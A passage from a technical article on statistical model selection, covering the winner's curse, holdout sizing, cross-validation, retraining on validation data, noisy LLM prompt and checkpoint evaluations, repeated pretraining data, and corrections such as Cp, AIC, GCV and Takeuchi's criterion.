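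When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every design on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and two adjacent designs swapped places on each of the other two. Comparisons were unreliable only when they tuned the designs on different data. When they tuned one design on the test set and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 designs moved up in the ranking.

These results do not contradict those of Schneider and colleagues, for three reasons.

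The busiest Kaggle competition had far more evaluation data than the reshuffling experiment. It had 249,344 public test examples, so the standard error of an accuracy was at most 0.1 percentage points. By the bound above, the best of 35,000 submissions fixed in advance would overstate its accuracy by at most about 0.5 points on average. In the reshuffling experiment, an 80/20 split of 500 examples leaves 100 for validation, so the standard error can be as high as 5 points.

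The spread in quality among candidates also varies. Kaggle submissions probably range from first attempts to the work of experienced teams, and the differences between the network designs that Fregonara and colleagues ranked were mostly larger than the noise. Randomly chosen settings for one learner often include many that are nearly as good as the best, so the spread is small and the efficiency is low.

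Finally, the studies measure different things. Roelofs and colleagues tested for meta-overfitting by comparing public and private scores. They deliberately ignored changes in rank, since noise alone can make submissions with similar scores swap places. A competition can therefore pass their test even if the best submission doesn't win, although the winner will then usually be nearly as good.

### Correcting the winner's reported loss

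The selected model's validation loss is, on average, lower than its expected loss on new data. A team without a separate test set can use the correction in Guan (2018), *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error*, which needs no further training.

1. Put the validation losses in a table with one row per example and one column per candidate, and split the rows at random into two halves.
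2. For each half, find the candidate with the lowest average loss on it, and subtract that loss from the same candidate's loss on the other half.
3. Average the two differences and divide by √2.
4. Add the result to the validation loss of the overall winner.

The second half of the validation set isn't used to choose the model with the lowest loss on the first half, so that model's loss on the second half is an unbiased estimate of its test loss. The difference between its losses on the two halves therefore estimates the winner's curse for a validation set of half the size. Noise is √2 times larger with half the examples, so the method divides this difference by √2 to estimate the winner's curse for the full set.

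If the team's candidates are equally good, the winner's loss on 500 examples is on average 0.026 lower than its true loss. Dividing by √2 gives 0.019, the correct adjustment for 1,000 examples. If t and s are both 0.01, the method adds about 0.015 instead of the correct 0.013, because noise affects the choice of winner more in the smaller halves. Guan proves that this error becomes negligible for large validation sets if every candidate is either practically as good as the best or clearly worse, but some of the team's candidates are in between.

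In Guan's simulations, the corrected error also slightly exceeded the true error when the input variables were informative. The simulations used 100 examples, five-fold cross-validation and a penalised classifier. When all ten input variables were informative, the true error was 0.090, the winner's cross-validated error averaged 0.071 and the corrected error averaged 0.099. When none of the ten was related to the outcome, the three figures were 0.50, 0.456 and 0.494.

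The correction is useful for comparing methods that had different numbers of attempts, though it does not change which candidate is chosen. In Guan's example, one method with a single setting to tune reaches a validation error of 0.10, and another with five settings reaches 0.06. The second method may not be better, because it had more chances to reach a low error by luck.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives a way to calculate a confidence interval for the winner's true score. As the winner's lead over the other candidates grows, the interval approaches the ordinary uncorrected one, because luck is less likely to have decided the selection.

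### Small evaluation sets for language models

Developers often compare language model checkpoints and prompts on very few questions, because the model has to generate an answer to each one. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for information. Verma at first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. The leading checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on NQ, two sets of factual questions. On 500 questions per dataset, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%.

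The 95% margin of error for an accuracy near 50% is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. Each fall could therefore be due to chance, but picking the highest score makes a fall more likely than a rise. On the larger sets, neighbouring checkpoints changed rank, while the version of the training method that had looked best stayed best. The number of questions may not fully explain the falls. Two evaluations of that version, both with 500 questions per dataset, gave overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not settled which is right, and lists differences in the question files and in how answers were extracted among the possible causes.

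Hu and Tang tested the effect of the number of questions under better control. In each round of their main experiment, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. They also scored the final version on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the 600. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, a set of banking queries, the score on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while the true accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

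Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not help. When Hu and Tang required a statistically significant improvement over the current version, the gain on a question-classification task was 7 to 12 points smaller than with the simple rule, because many real improvements were too small to reach significance on so few questions. A rule that checked the winner on a second half of the questions scored 1.6 points lower than the simple rule on average, which is within the noise.

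Using more questions per candidate also leaves less of the budget for trying candidates. Hu and Tang tested this with two automatic prompt optimisers. MIPROv2 chooses from a fixed pool of instructions, and on the classification task it gained 11.4 points with 256 validation questions and 5.8 with 16. GEPA keeps generating new instructions until its budget runs out. Its real gain on the same task was about 19 points whatever the size of the validation set, because smaller sets allowed it to try far more instructions. The gain measured on the validation set was much less reliable. With 16 questions it was 38.8 points, while the real gain was 19.2.

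Successive halving scores every prompt on a few questions, drops the worse half, doubles the number of questions for the rest, and repeats until one prompt is left. With 64 prompts and a budget of 3,840 answers, the first round uses only ten questions per prompt, so it can easily drop the best one. Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*, reduce this risk by repeating the process with different numbers of starting prompts and questions. They then choose only among the prompts scored on the whole validation set.

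Whichever selection method a team uses, it can measure its real progress on questions it never uses for selection. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 such questions, which added a tenth to the cost of a search with 16 selection questions. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical gain. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more thorough version for a finished shortlist of prompts. They split a separate pool of questions many times, weight the prompts by their scores on one part, evaluate that weighted choice on the other part, and average the results. The average estimates how well the procedure of choosing from the shortlist performs, not how well the winning prompt performs.

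## How much data to hold out, and when to train on it after all

Each example the team holds out makes its choice among the 20 candidates more reliable but makes all 20 slightly worse. Which effect is larger depends on the learning curve, which describes how a model's test loss falls as the number of training examples grows.

### The price of a held-out example

Suppose that a candidate trained on n examples has, on average, a test loss 10/√n above the loss it would reach with unlimited data. This excess loss is 0.1054 with 9,000 training examples and 0.1118 with 8,000, so holding out 2,000 examples instead of 1,000 raises the average test loss by 0.0064. The larger holdout also reduces the model-specific noise from 0.010 to 0.007. If the candidates' test losses have a standard deviation of 0.01, the selection efficiency rises from 71% to 82% and the expected gain from selection rises from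 0.0132 to 0.0152. Overall, the larger holdout raises the selected model's expected test loss by 0.0044.

The same calculation for other sizes gives the following results.

| Examples held out | Excess loss of the average candidate | Gain from selection | Excess loss of the chosen candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1005 | 0.0056 | 0.0949 |
| 250 | 0.1013 | 0.0084 | 0.0929 |
| 500 | 0.1026 | 0.0108 | 0.0918 |
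| 1,000 | 0.1054 | 0.0132 | 0.0922 |
| 2,000 | 0.1118 | 0.0152 | 0.0966 |
| 5,000 | 0.1414 | 0.0170 | 0.1244 |

The best size is about 650 examples, but any size from 300 to 1,000 comes within 0.001 of the best result. The best size depends heavily on the learning curve, and would be about 2,700 if the excess loss were 1/√n.

The team can estimate its own curve by training one candidate on 4,500 examples and again on 9,000. The curve above predicts a difference of 0.044 between the two runs, about three times the standard error of a comparison on 1,000 held-out examples.

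### Holding out or penalising complexity

The alternative is to train on all 10,000 examples and choose by the training loss plus a penalty for each model's complexity. *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1997) compares two such penalties against holding out 10% of the data. Vapnik's Guaranteed Risk Minimization derives its penalty from a worst-case bound on the generalisation gap. The Minimum Description Length principle selects the model that gives the shortest coded description of the training labels.

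The test problem divided a line into 100 equal stretches with alternating labels, and flipped each label with 20% probability. The candidates were step functions with more and more switches, each fitted to minimise training error. Below about 1,000 examples, Minimum Description Length had the lowest error, and from about 1,000 to 2,500, Vapnik's method did. The hold-out method's error was between theirs in both ranges, and above 2,500 examples all three had similar errors.

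Vapnik's method chose too few switches when data were scarce, whereas Minimum Description Length fitted every flipped label until the sample was large enough, then dropped abruptly to about 100 switches. With 40% of labels flipped, Minimum Description Length was still fitting the noise at 15,000 examples. Halving Vapnik's penalty reduced the error on small samples but caused overfitting on larger ones.

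Kearns and colleagues also proved that this weakness is general. Any rule based only on training error and complexity has a large error on at least one of two particular types of problem, while a hold-out has a small error on both. A second theorem limits how much worse a hold-out can be than any other method. The limit is the sum of two terms. The first comes from training on fewer examples, and is large only if the learning curve drops suddenly between the reduced and the full number. The second comes from validating on a limited set, and shrinks as the held-out share grows.

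The hold-out was not the best method at any sample size in the experiment, but it had to use a model trained on only 90% of the data. Retraining on all the data can remove this handicap.

### Retraining the winner on everything

After choosing a model, the team can train a new one with the same settings on all 10,000 examples. *Train on Validation* (Tennenholtz, Zahavy and Mannor, 2018) describes this as the most common way to get the held-out data back for training. Retraining takes one extra run and lowers the average excess loss from 0.1054 to 0.1000.

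The retrained model keeps only the part of the winner's advantage that comes from its settings. Suppose, as before, that the training seed varies each candidate's test loss with a standard deviation of 0.005. Seeds then account for a quarter of the variance among candidates, so a quarter of the expected gain from selection is due to lucky seeds. Retraining loses that quarter, 0.0033, but gains 0.0054 from the extra data. With the flatter 1/√n curve, the extra data would gain only 0.0005, and the team should keep the model it has.

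A larger validation set does much less harm if the chosen model is then retrained on all the data. Holding out 2,000 examples and retraining gives a final excess loss of 0.089, compared with 0.090 for 1,000. The remaining risk is that the candidates rank differently when trained on more data. Suppose that, with n training examples, a strongly regularised candidate has an excess loss of 0.021 + 8/√n and a rival has 10/√n, both measured from the same baseline. The regularised candidate is better by 0.007 at 5,000 training examples but worse by 0.001 at 10,000.

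The team also has no validation loss for the retrained model, only for the earlier one, and settings such as the number of training steps may no longer be right for the larger dataset. Holding out 200 examples would help catch a failed run, but the standard error of the loss on them is 0.07, far too large to confirm an improvement of 0.002.

As a compromise, Tennenholtz and colleagues propose adding a random share of the validation examples to the training data while still using the whole validation set to choose a model. They tested this on handwritten digits, with 50,000 training and 10,000 validation images, by choosing k in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each image by a vote among the k most similar stored ones. They could add up to half of the validation images without changing the chosen k, and test accuracy rose by 0.7%.

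That result is weak evidence because the best value was k = 1, which leakage favours because a leaked image is its own nearest neighbour. A second experiment with altered validation and test images is more convincing, since k = 3 remained the choice. The theory covers much less than the experiments do, as it justifies adding each validation example with a probability of about one over the size of the validation set, or about one example in total on average.

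### Cross-validation and its cost

In five-fold cross-validation, the team would split its data into five parts of 2,000 and train every candidate five times, each time holding out a different part and using the other 8,000 examples. Every example contributes one held-out loss, so the model-specific noise falls to about 0.003. Averaging over five runs also reduces the noise from training seeds. The team would use the results only to choose settings, so it would still have to train a final model on all the data.

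The next table compares the options, assuming that the folds' errors are nearly independent and that candidates trained on 8,000 examples rank as they would if trained on 10,000. Computation is the number of examples processed in one pass of every training run, relative to the first row.

| Procedure | Training runs | Computation | Excess loss of the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out 1,000, keep the winner | 20 | 1 | 0.092 |
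| Hold out 1,000, retrain | 21 | 1.1 | 0.090 |
| Hold out 2,000, retrain | 21 | 0.9 | 0.089 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, retrain | 101 | 4.5 | 0.085 |
| Five-fold, repeated five times, retrain | 501 | 22 | 0.085 |

Repeating cross-validation with new random splits adds little here because the first round has already scored every example. Further rounds average out only the randomness of the splits and training runs, and that randomness matters more with a few hundred examples. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time, would take 200,000 training runs, though some methods have shortcuts that avoid refitting.

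The guaranteed benefit of cross-validation is smaller than the table suggests. According to *Quantitative Prediction Bounds*, a page of Langford's research summaries, K-fold cross-validation on a dataset is at least as good as holding out 1/K of it. For the team, that guarantees only the precision of a 2,000-example hold-out.

### A new split for every candidate

All these procedures score the candidates on the same held-out examples, so that the shared noise cancels. In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) instead tested drawing a new random split for each candidate, which requires no extra training runs.

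Drawing a separate random validation set for each candidate would be a mistake for the team. Two random sets of 1,000 examples share about 100, so the correlation between two candidates' errors would fall from 0.9 to 0.09. The model-specific noise would rise from 0.010 to 0.030, and the selection efficiency would drop from 71% to 31%.

Yet reshuffling often helped in the benchmarks of Nagler and colleagues, where Schneider and colleagues also measured overtuning. When ROC AUC was the score and each winner was retrained on all the data, a reshuffled 80/20 hold-out led to about the same test performance as ordinary five-fold cross-validation and needed a fifth as many training runs.

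Their explanation is that, on a fixed split, errors in validation loss are more correlated between similar settings, because these produce similar models that do well or badly on the same examples. One unlucky split can therefore raise the validation losses of all the settings near the best one, so the search ends in a worse region. With separate splits, the errors are more independent, so some of the good settings probably still score well. Reshuffling helps when many candidates are nearly as good as the best and the errors on a fixed split are only weakly correlated. In simulations where the errors were strongly correlated, it made the choice worse.

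Reshuffling barely changed the results of five-fold cross-validation, as the theory predicts, because every example is still scored once for each candidate. With log loss and small samples, reshuffling usually made results worse. A team with a few fixed candidates and a high measured correlation should therefore use the same split for all of them, while reshuffling is reasonable to try in a large search with a single hold-out set.

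### What a cross-validated loss estimates

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) show in *Cross-validation* that a method's cross-validated loss is better understood as an estimate of its average test loss over many training sets of the same kind than as an estimate for the final model trained on all the data.

Their proof covers linear regression fitted by least squares, with normally distributed noise. The fitted coefficients are then independent of the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted outcomes. The cross-validated loss depends only on the residuals and the model's test loss only on the coefficients, so for given inputs the cross-validated loss carries no information about whether this sample produced a good or a bad model. The average loss over training sets is a suitable target for choosing settings for a new training run. If the team intends to keep a finished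 model, a separate hold-out measures the loss of that model itself.

The error bars on a cross-validation estimate are less reliable than the estimate itself. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the held-out losses by √n, as if the losses were independent. But each example helps to train the models that score the other folds, so the folds' errors are correlated and the formula gives too small a standard error. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 input variables, four of which mattered. Intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times wider to miss it at the intended rate.

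No formula can fully correct this from one round of cross-validation, because no unbiased estimate of the variance exists in that case (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004). Bates and colleagues add further splits inside the training folds, which they call nested cross-validation, and this gave roughly correct intervals in many of their examples. Bayle, Bayle and colleagues (2020) prove that simple intervals are valid in large samples for stable methods, whose predictions change little when one training example changes. Those intervals are for the average loss of the models fitted to the folds, and it is unclear how well the guarantee applies to samples as small as 90.

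### When cross-validation finds the better method

Even without good error bars, cross-validation can order methods correctly. Lei gives a strengthened version of a condition for this that Yang published in 2007. It covers two methods for regression with squared loss, one worse than the other by at least a fixed proportion. Let E be the worse method's average squared distance from the best possible predictor, and m the number of held-out examples. The difference between the two methods is of order E, and the standard error of the comparison is of order √(E/m). If m × E grows without limit as data accumulate, the difference outweighs the error and the probability of picking the better method goes to one.

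Flexible methods usually satisfy this condition because their E shrinks more slowly than 1/n. If E is 1/√n, for example, holding out any fixed share of the data is enough. The exception is again a correctly specified regression with a fixed number of coefficients, where E shrinks as 1/n. The held-out examples must then outnumber the training examples by an ever larger factor, and ordinary K-fold cross-validation never holds out that many.

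Lei illustrates the second case with data whose true average is 0 and whose variance is 1. One method always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction, and the other predicts the average of its training examples. With normal data and a single split, the probability of choosing the worse method is arctan(2√(n/m))/π, where n is now the number of training examples. Whatever the size of the dataset, this probability is 42% when 80% of the data is used for training, 35% when half is, and 19% when 10% is.

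Mistakenly choosing a model that predicts the average of 8,000 examples adds only 1/8,000 to the expected squared error, so the mistake hardly affects prediction, though it matters if the goal is to identify the true model. Arlot and Celisse cite a 2005 proof, also by Yang, that no selection procedure can be optimal for both identification and prediction in regression. To identify a simple true model without holding out most of the data, Lei suggests keeping every candidate that cross-validation cannot distinguish from the best, then choosing the simplest.

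Yang's condition covers which of two methods is better, but the size of the difference is harder to establish. Bayle and colleagues trace the misleading intervals for two similar Lasso fits, described earlier, to a ratio that must shrink to zero for the usual intervals to be valid. The ratio is n times the effect of replacing one training example on the loss difference, divided by the variance of that difference across test examples. For a single Lasso fit it does shrink to zero. For two fits with nearly equal penalties, the variance falls as 1/n² while the effect of replacing an example falls no faster than 1/n^2.5. The ratio therefore grows at least as fast as √n, and more data makes the problem worse.

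### Scoring examples before training on them

An example can be used for training after it has been used for validation. Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999), in *Beating the Holdout*, call this progressive validation. The procedure scores the current model on a new example, adds the example to the training set, retrains and moves on to the next example. They find the resulting estimate in many ways as good as that of a single hold-out, while using on average half as many examples for testing.

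Lei analyses a version for methods that learn from a stream of data, in which the score is the running sum of these losses. Leave-one-out cross-validation is similar, but it can fail to pick the better of two methods however much data there is. The running sum does pick the better method in the long run, provided that one method keeps a clear advantage and the influence of any single past data point on predictions shrinks fast enough. The proof does not quite cover the average in Lei's example, because it requires that influence to shrink faster than 1/n, and in an average it shrinks exactly as 1/n.

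Pretraining, the first and largest stage in training a language model, produces a held-out score with no extra computation if it passes through the text only once. The training program computes the loss on each batch before using that batch to update the weights. As *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) explains, the weights are then independent of the batch, so the loss is an unbiased estimate of the test loss at that moment. The "training loss" that developers plot for such a run is therefore a held-out loss, unlike a loss computed on data the model has already trained on. For this reason, *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) concluded that a separate validation set is not crucial.

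This held-out loss comes from a slightly different model at every batch, so a smoothed curve lags behind the current model. It also measures performance only on the training mixture of text. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the order of models by loss on held-out training documents agreed with their order by average benchmark score only 42% of the time, compared with 94% for loss on a chosen set of code.

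### Repeated and duplicated data

Training loss stops being a held-out measure as soon as the model sees a text for the second time. *Skywork* (2023) states that training and validation loss are equivalent only if the run uses the data exactly once. Hoffmann and colleagues used training loss as their main measure in an influential study of how to scale language models. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) extended that work to repeated data and switched to held-out loss, because models trained on less unique text overfitted and so had lower training losses.

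Training on the same data a few times often does little harm, but the number of passes before overfitting begins varies. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models repeatedly on 10 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models reached the minimum earlier. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), four passes caused no overfitting, but 128 passes caused clear overfitting in models trained mainly to predict the next token. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) used only 7.4 million tokens of Korean text. The smaller of its two models reached its lowest validation loss, 4.97, after about five passes, and the loss had risen to 7.80 after 32.

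When training data is repeated, choosing settings by training loss can give the wrong answer. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* compared batch sizes for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens. Late in training, batches of 16 and 512 sequences both had lower training losses than batches of 64, but batches of 64 had the best validation loss, at 2.977 compared with 3.124 for batches of 512. To reduce noise, the study measured validation loss on 100 million tokens, where two earlier studies had used 4 and 10 million. When text is scarce enough to need repeating, holding out that much is a real loss of training data.

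Duplicates cause the same problem on a smaller scale, even in a single pass. In the production run described in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), some long documents produced identical chunks of text. Sorting placed the copies at matching positions in each of 16 portions of the data, so the training loss dipped 16 times in every phase of training.

A separate validation set can also contain copies of training documents. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found 45 validation documents with exact copies in the training data, about 0.8% of the set. If a model had memorised all of them, and its loss on other text were about 3, its validation loss would be too low by about 0.024. Some of the recipe changes in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* made a smaller difference than that. The bias would cancel between two models that had memorised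 the copies equally well, but a model trained for more passes would probably have memorised more.

Developers also have to choose the held-out documents at random. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes language models trained on Polish texts from before 1918, the training program used the common default of sorting the files by name and holding out the final 1% of the text. Because the file names began with the source, the whole validation set came from one digital library, and none of that library's documents were left for training. The models' loss per token was 0.14 to 0.16 higher on that library's texts than on the main source, but only because its tokens were longer. The loss per byte was lower. With a split by document across both sources, the validation loss was 0.03 to 0.07 above the training loss and fell throughout the run.

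## Estimating test loss by correcting the training loss

For some kinds of model, we can calculate the average generalisation gap. Adding this average to the training loss gives an estimate of the test loss, and every example can go into training. The penalties that Kearns and colleagues added to the training loss were not estimates of the gap.

### Why the average gap can be calculated

Suppose that each outcome y is a true average μ for its input plus noise ε, which has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent between examples. If the fitted model predicts ŷ, its squared error on a training example is

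(y − ŷ)² = (μ − ŷ)² + 2ε(μ − ŷ) + ε².

Now draw a second outcome at the same input, with fresh noise. The first and last terms are the same on average, so any gap comes from the middle term. For the fresh outcome this term averages zero, because the fresh noise played no part in fitting the model. (This is the cross-term that averaged zero in Wager's cross-validated losses, for the same reason.) For the training outcome it does not average zero, because an outcome that happens to be high pulls the prediction up with it. Its average is minus twice the covariance between y and ŷ, so

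expected gap = (2/n) × the sum of cov(y, ŷ) over the n training examples.

A model that always predicts the same number has zero covariance and no gap. A method that stores its training examples reproduces each outcome exactly, so the covariance is σ² and the gap is 2σ². Its training loss is zero, and its test loss is 2σ² because the stored and fresh outcomes have independent noise, each with variance σ².

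In least-squares regression, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. The weight of an example's own outcome in its own prediction is its leverage. The covariance for that example is σ² times its leverage, and the leverages add up to the number of coefficients, d. The expected gap is therefore 2σ²d/n, which gives the criterion that the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1973:

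Mallows' Cp = training loss + 2σ²d/n.

Mallows scaled the formula differently, but the order of the models is the same. The formula holds even if the regression leaves out variables that matter, because the derivation assumes nothing about μ. It requires a value for σ², which people usually estimate from the residuals of the largest model they are considering.

For models that output probabilities, the usual loss is cross-entropy, and the matching correction is Akaike's information criterion, AIC. Its usual form is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and dividing by 2n puts it on the scale of an average loss:

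AIC / 2n = training loss + d/n.

With 10,000 examples, 50 extra parameters must lower the training loss by more than 0.005 to improve the AIC. Unlike Cp, AIC assumes that some setting of the model's parameters gives the true probabilities. It also requires many examples per parameter.

### The effective number of parameters

Counting coefficients no longer works when a penalty restrains them or the model is not linear in them. With a penalty, statisticians instead use the sum of the leverages as the effective number of parameters. For nonlinear models, *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Zhou and Landsittel, 2026) uses a definition by Ye that covers any fitting procedure. This definition adds up, over the examples, how much each fitted value changes when its own outcome changes.

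They applied it to small neural networks with one hidden layer and yes-or-no labels. Such a label cannot change by a small amount, so they flipped a tenth of the labels at a time, retraining the network each time, until they had flipped every label once. They repeated this cycle 100 times. For each example, they then fitted a straight line to the predicted probabilities against the labels and used its slope as the leverage. The 200 simulated labels had no relation to the inputs, so the networks could fit only noise.

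Zhou and Landsittel compared this with an estimate based on the link between AIC and cross-validation. If AIC is right, the total held-out loss exceeds the total training loss by roughly the number of parameters, so the difference between the two totals is another estimate of that number. The table shows both estimates for networks with ten hidden units.

| Inputs | Weights in the network | Label flipping, weight decay 0.01 | Cross-validation, weight decay 0.01 | Label flipping, weight decay 0.1 | Cross-validation, weight decay 0.1 |
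|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yes-or-no | 41 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 continuous | 41 | 39 | 57 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 8 continuous | 101 | 178 | 404 | 116 | 149 |

The first network has two yes-or-no inputs, which have only four combinations, so it can make at most four different predictions, however many weights it has. With continuous inputs, the same 41 weights give 39 effective parameters or 7, depending on the weight decay. The last network has more effective parameters than weights, because training can make a nonlinear network fit its labels more closely than a linear model with the same number of coefficients.

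The two estimates disagree most for that last network, where the cross-validation estimate of 404 has a standard error of 57, while the standard error for label flipping is about 1. This is probably because a network that has fitted noise gives some held-out labels a probability near zero, which makes their cross-entropy very large. The estimates were closer when the labels came from the same kind of network as the one being fitted.

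Each estimate took 1,000 training runs per dataset, while plain ten-fold cross-validation takes ten. Someone who only wants to choose a model should therefore cross-validate the candidates directly, unless a formula gives the effective number without retraining.

Label flipping can account for variable selection, which counting coefficients misses. Suppose someone uses the outcomes to pick the 10 most promising of 100 input variables, then fits 10 coefficients. Setting d = 10 in Cp or AIC ignores the search, which also adapted to noise in the outcomes. Repeating the search after each flip would include its effect.

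### Leave-one-out without refitting

When predictions are weighted sums of the outcomes, leave-one-out cross-validation needs only one fit. The argument takes three steps.

1. Fit the model to every example except one, and note what it predicts for the missing example.
2. Put the missing example back with that prediction in place of its real outcome. The fit does not change, because it already passes through the added point.
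3. Change the outcome from the prediction to its real value. The fitted value at that point moves by the leverage times the change.

Rearranging step 3 gives

held-out residual = training residual / (1 − leverage).

An example with a leverage of 0.1 and a training residual of 0.9 would have had a residual of 1.0 if the model had not trained on it. Averaging the squares of these corrected residuals over the training set gives the exact leave-one-out loss.

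Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, use the leave-one-out formula for kernel regression, which is penalised linear regression on a large, possibly infinite, set of features computed from the inputs. They also derive a version for accuracy. In one test they took four image networks pretrained on the large ImageNet collection and refitted only the top layer, using 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The leave-one-out accuracies were within 1.2 percentage points of the accuracies on separate test images and ranked the four networks correctly. They also ranked the networks correctly when the layers below the top one had random weights.

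The lower layers were trained on other images. If they had been trained on the same 10,000 images, the shortcut would remove an image's influence from the top layer only, and the estimate could be too optimistic.

### Generalised cross-validation

Generalised cross-validation (GCV), which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978, replaces each leverage in the leave-one-out formula with the average leverage. Writing p for the effective number of parameters,

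GCV = training loss / (1 − p/n)².

When p/n is small, the GCV score is close to the training loss times (1 + 2p/n). This is Cp with the training loss used as the estimate of σ², so GCV needs no separate estimate of the noise variance.

Suppose a linear regression has n = 1,000 examples, d = 100 coefficients, noise variance 1 and independent, normally distributed inputs, and the model is correct. Fitting the coefficients removes a tenth of the noise variance from the residuals, so the expected training loss is 0.90. GCV divides this by 0.9² and gives 1.11. The true expected test loss is 1 + d/(n − d − 1), which is also 1.11. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of coefficients.

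| Coefficients, d | Training loss | Cp with known noise | GCV | True test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 10.0 | 10.1 |

Cp performs worse because its derivation assumes new outcomes at the training inputs. Outcomes at new inputs are harder to predict, and the difference becomes large when there are few examples per coefficient.

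The test loss rises steeply as the number of coefficients approaches the number of examples. Bachmann and colleagues found this in a regression on random features with 5,000 images of handwritten digits. The test loss peaked when there were about as many features as images and fell again with more features, and the leave-one-out loss followed it throughout.

### How noisy the corrected loss is

In the regression with 100 coefficients, GCV has a standard error of about 0.05. Holding out 200 of the 1,000 examples instead would give a validation loss with a standard error of about 0.11. It would also raise the expected test loss from 1.11 to 1.14, since only 800 examples would be left for training. A validation set would need about 900 fresh examples to match GCV's precision.

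Much of the 0.05 is noise that the candidates share, which cancels when they are compared. For example, if ten of the 100 input variables have no effect on the outcome, a regression that omits them has an expected test loss 0.012 lower than the full regression. The difference between the two models' GCV values has a standard error of only about 0.006, and GCV selects the smaller model in about 97% of samples. A validation set of 200, with both models fitted to the other 800 examples, selects it about 80% of the time.

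GCV still wrongly selects the larger model when the ten useless coefficients happen to fit the noise especially well. In those samples, these coefficients also increase the loss on new data the most.

GCV does not remove the winner's curse either, so the lowest of 20 GCV values is still too low on average. Dependence between examples is a more serious problem. If the data contain ten scans of each patient, leaving out one scan keeps the other nine scans of that patient in the training set, and both the leave-one-out loss and GCV will underestimate the loss on new patients.

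### GCV on features from neural networks

These formulas apply to a neural network used only to compute features. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) tested GCV this way in *More Than a Toy*. For each image, they computed the gradient of the network's output with respect to every weight, and used these gradients as features in a kernel regression. A small change to the weights changes the output in proportion to the gradients, so the regression approximates training the whole network a short distance from its starting point.

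They did this for image networks with 18 to 101 layers on five datasets, varying the number of training images and the strength of the penalty. GCV used only the training data, and its correlation with the measured test loss was between 0.979 and 0.999, depending on the dataset. More than 90% of the estimates had absolute and relative errors of at most 0.09. An estimate based on the size of the fitted coefficients correlated negatively with the test loss on every dataset.

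GCV also predicted how fast the loss falls with more data. On CIFAR-10, the loss of the best-tuned regression fell as n^−0.16, and GCV predicted n^−0.18. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the actual and predicted rates were both n^−0.12. Deciding how much data to hold out requires this learning curve, which GCV can estimate for this kind of model without a validation set.

The estimates are for the regression, not for the network fine-tuned in the ordinary way, which was more accurate. On CIFAR-10 the regression misclassified 6.7% of test images and the fine-tuned network 4.3%. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, the figures were 21.3% and 15.3%.

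Wei and colleagues also proved that GCV approaches the test loss as the data grow, under a condition from random matrix theory on how the features vary. Their error bound gets worse as the penalty gets weaker. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024) proves a similar result for a range of penalties that includes zero. With no penalty and more features than examples, the model fits its training data perfectly. GCV can still estimate the test loss in this case, because the training loss and the factor (1 − p/n)² go to zero together as the penalty shrinks, and their ratio approaches a finite value.

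### Takeuchi's criterion

AIC adds the same penalty, 1/n, for every parameter, which is right only if the model is correct. Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC, 1976) drops that assumption.

The correction is easiest to derive with a single parameter. Let θ* be the value with the lowest test loss. The slope of the test loss is zero there, but the slope of the training loss is a random amount g, because the sample differs from the population. If C is the variance of the slope from one example to the next, then g has variance C/n. Let H be the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply it rises on either side of θ*. Moving a small distance u away from θ* changes the training loss by gu + ½Hu² and the test loss by ½Hu².

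1. Training moves the parameter to the minimum of the training loss, at u = −g/H.
2. The training loss is then lower than at θ* by g²/(2H).
3. The test loss is higher than at θ* by the same amount, g²/(2H).
4. At θ* itself, the two losses are equal on average, so the gap is g²/H, which averages C/(nH).

With many parameters, C and H become matrices. C is the gradient covariance, which describes how much the examples disagree about the direction in which to move the parameters, and H describes the curvature in every direction. The result is

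expected gap ≈ Tr(CH⁻¹)/n,

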